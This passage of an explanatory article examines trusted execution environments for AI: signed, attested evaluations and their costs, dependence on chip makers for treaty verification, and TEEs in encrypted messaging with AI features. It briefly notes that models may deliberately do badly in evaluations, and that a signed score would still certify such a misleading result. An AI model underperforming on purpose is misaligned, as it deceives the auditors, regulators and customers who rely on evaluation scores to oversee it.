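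| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Exam questions correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

A test that used 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The ratio they report, 21.7, is for the processor without a TEE. The compressed model also scored lower on the exam questions, so a provider that used step 1 would publish the score of a slightly worse model than the one it sells.

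Most of the expense came from not using a GPU, and the authors expected a version with protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. *OpenPcc* and a study by Schambach and colleagues later reported more encouraging results for similar models on protected GPUs, with slowdowns between a few percent and about 63%. Researchers have since proposed related schemes for attested tests, re-running and deployment. In June 2026, though, Gloria Z described the research as promising work on small models in a processor's TEE that needed testing with leading models in real services.

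A signed score does not show that the test was good. Because the questions are secret, customers have to rely on the auditor and the regulator who agreed on them. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately do badly in evaluations, and the protocol would still sign such a model's misleading result.

### Auditing the chips themselves

A reviewer could read all of a service's software and still depend on a chip that nobody outside its maker has examined. Gloria Z considers this dependence the biggest obstacle to using TEEs to enforce rules on AI. She wrote her analysis during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and the views are her own. Customers cannot inspect chip designs, factories or supply chains. If a maker let an inspector in, everyone else would have to trust the inspector.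 Whoever controls the maker's certification keys could also forge reports, as a thief with a stolen key can.

How much this matters depends on who might cheat. A GPU company that wants to save money by running a cheaper model has no access to Intel's keys. Gloria Z is mainly concerned with international treaties, where the suspect may be a government that has influence over a chip maker and its own guards at the data centre. A regulator would also face the problem that attestation covers one virtual machine, while the same hardware may run others. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could do 10^24 operations in about 100 days, enough to reach a limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. The insurer only needs to know about the machines that handled its claims.

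She proposes replacing closed chip designs with open ones. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the security component that holds a chip's keys and measures its start-up, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain open designs. This is an advance, but it covers a small part of a server processor, and a published design does not prove that the factory followed it. For the keys, she suggests spreading trust over several companies, or deriving a chip's identity from tiny variations in its manufacture so that the maker never has to install a secret. She still lists dependence on chip makers among the problems with no settled solution.

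Schnabl and colleagues' more immediate answer is to run the same test on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can rely on a signature it trusts. But every TEE would hold the weights and the questions, so a single compromised one could leak them.

Defenders also point to how widely the technology is already used. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the forum of the blockchain company Flashbots, cites Apple's cloud service, the messaging app Signal and 40% of the blocks on the Ethereum blockchain. Wide use gives researchers a reason to look for flaws and makers a reason to fix them, but it does not mean that anyone has inspected the chips.

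### Encrypted messages

The other large dispute is about messaging apps. With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices can read a conversation, and the company that carries the messages cannot. But some AI features need more computing power than a phone has, so the message has to go to a company's server. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) do not accept that a TEE on that server resolves the conflict. They worry less about AI features that run entirely on the phone. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages*, written by researchers, concludes that TEEs fall short of the strict confidentiality that end-to-end encryption provides.

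Encryption between two phones can be secure even if every server along the way is hostile. A trusted execution environment (TEE), by contrast, has to keep the data in, run exactly the expected software and prove both to the user, and ACLU of Oregon stresses that it needs to do all three at once. The faults at Meta, Phala and NEAR AI each broke one of these requirements or could have. Signal adds that platform companies still decide which guarantees to offer, according to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026). Consent is another issue, because when one person uses an AI summary, it exposes what everyone else in the chat wrote. EFF wants phones' built-in AI to stay out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

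Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, defends confidential computing as the most credible way to combine advanced AI with reasonable data protection, though he calls Meta's transparency still partial. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the private messaging app Signal, has also turned to TEEs. His open-source chatbot, Confer, runs in one and lets users verify its software, according to an Ars Technica article reproduced by SoylentNews. The article also reports that in 2025 a US court made OpenAI preserve all its ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted. Such an order overrides a provider's promise to delete data. A provider that cannot read the chats would have to change its software to comply, and users who check a public log of its software could notice the change.

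Much of the disagreement about TEEs comes from comparing them with different things. They protect messages less well than a system in which no server ever sees the message, but better than an ordinary cloud chatbot, whose provider's staff can read everything. For the burst-pipe claim, the relevant comparison is with the chatbot, because the customer expects the insurer to read the claim and the insurer already sends it to other companies. That would change if an employee discussed the claim with the customer on WhatsApp and used Meta's AI to summarise the conversation. The customer may have chosen WhatsApp because no server could read the messages, and nobody would have asked them about the summary.
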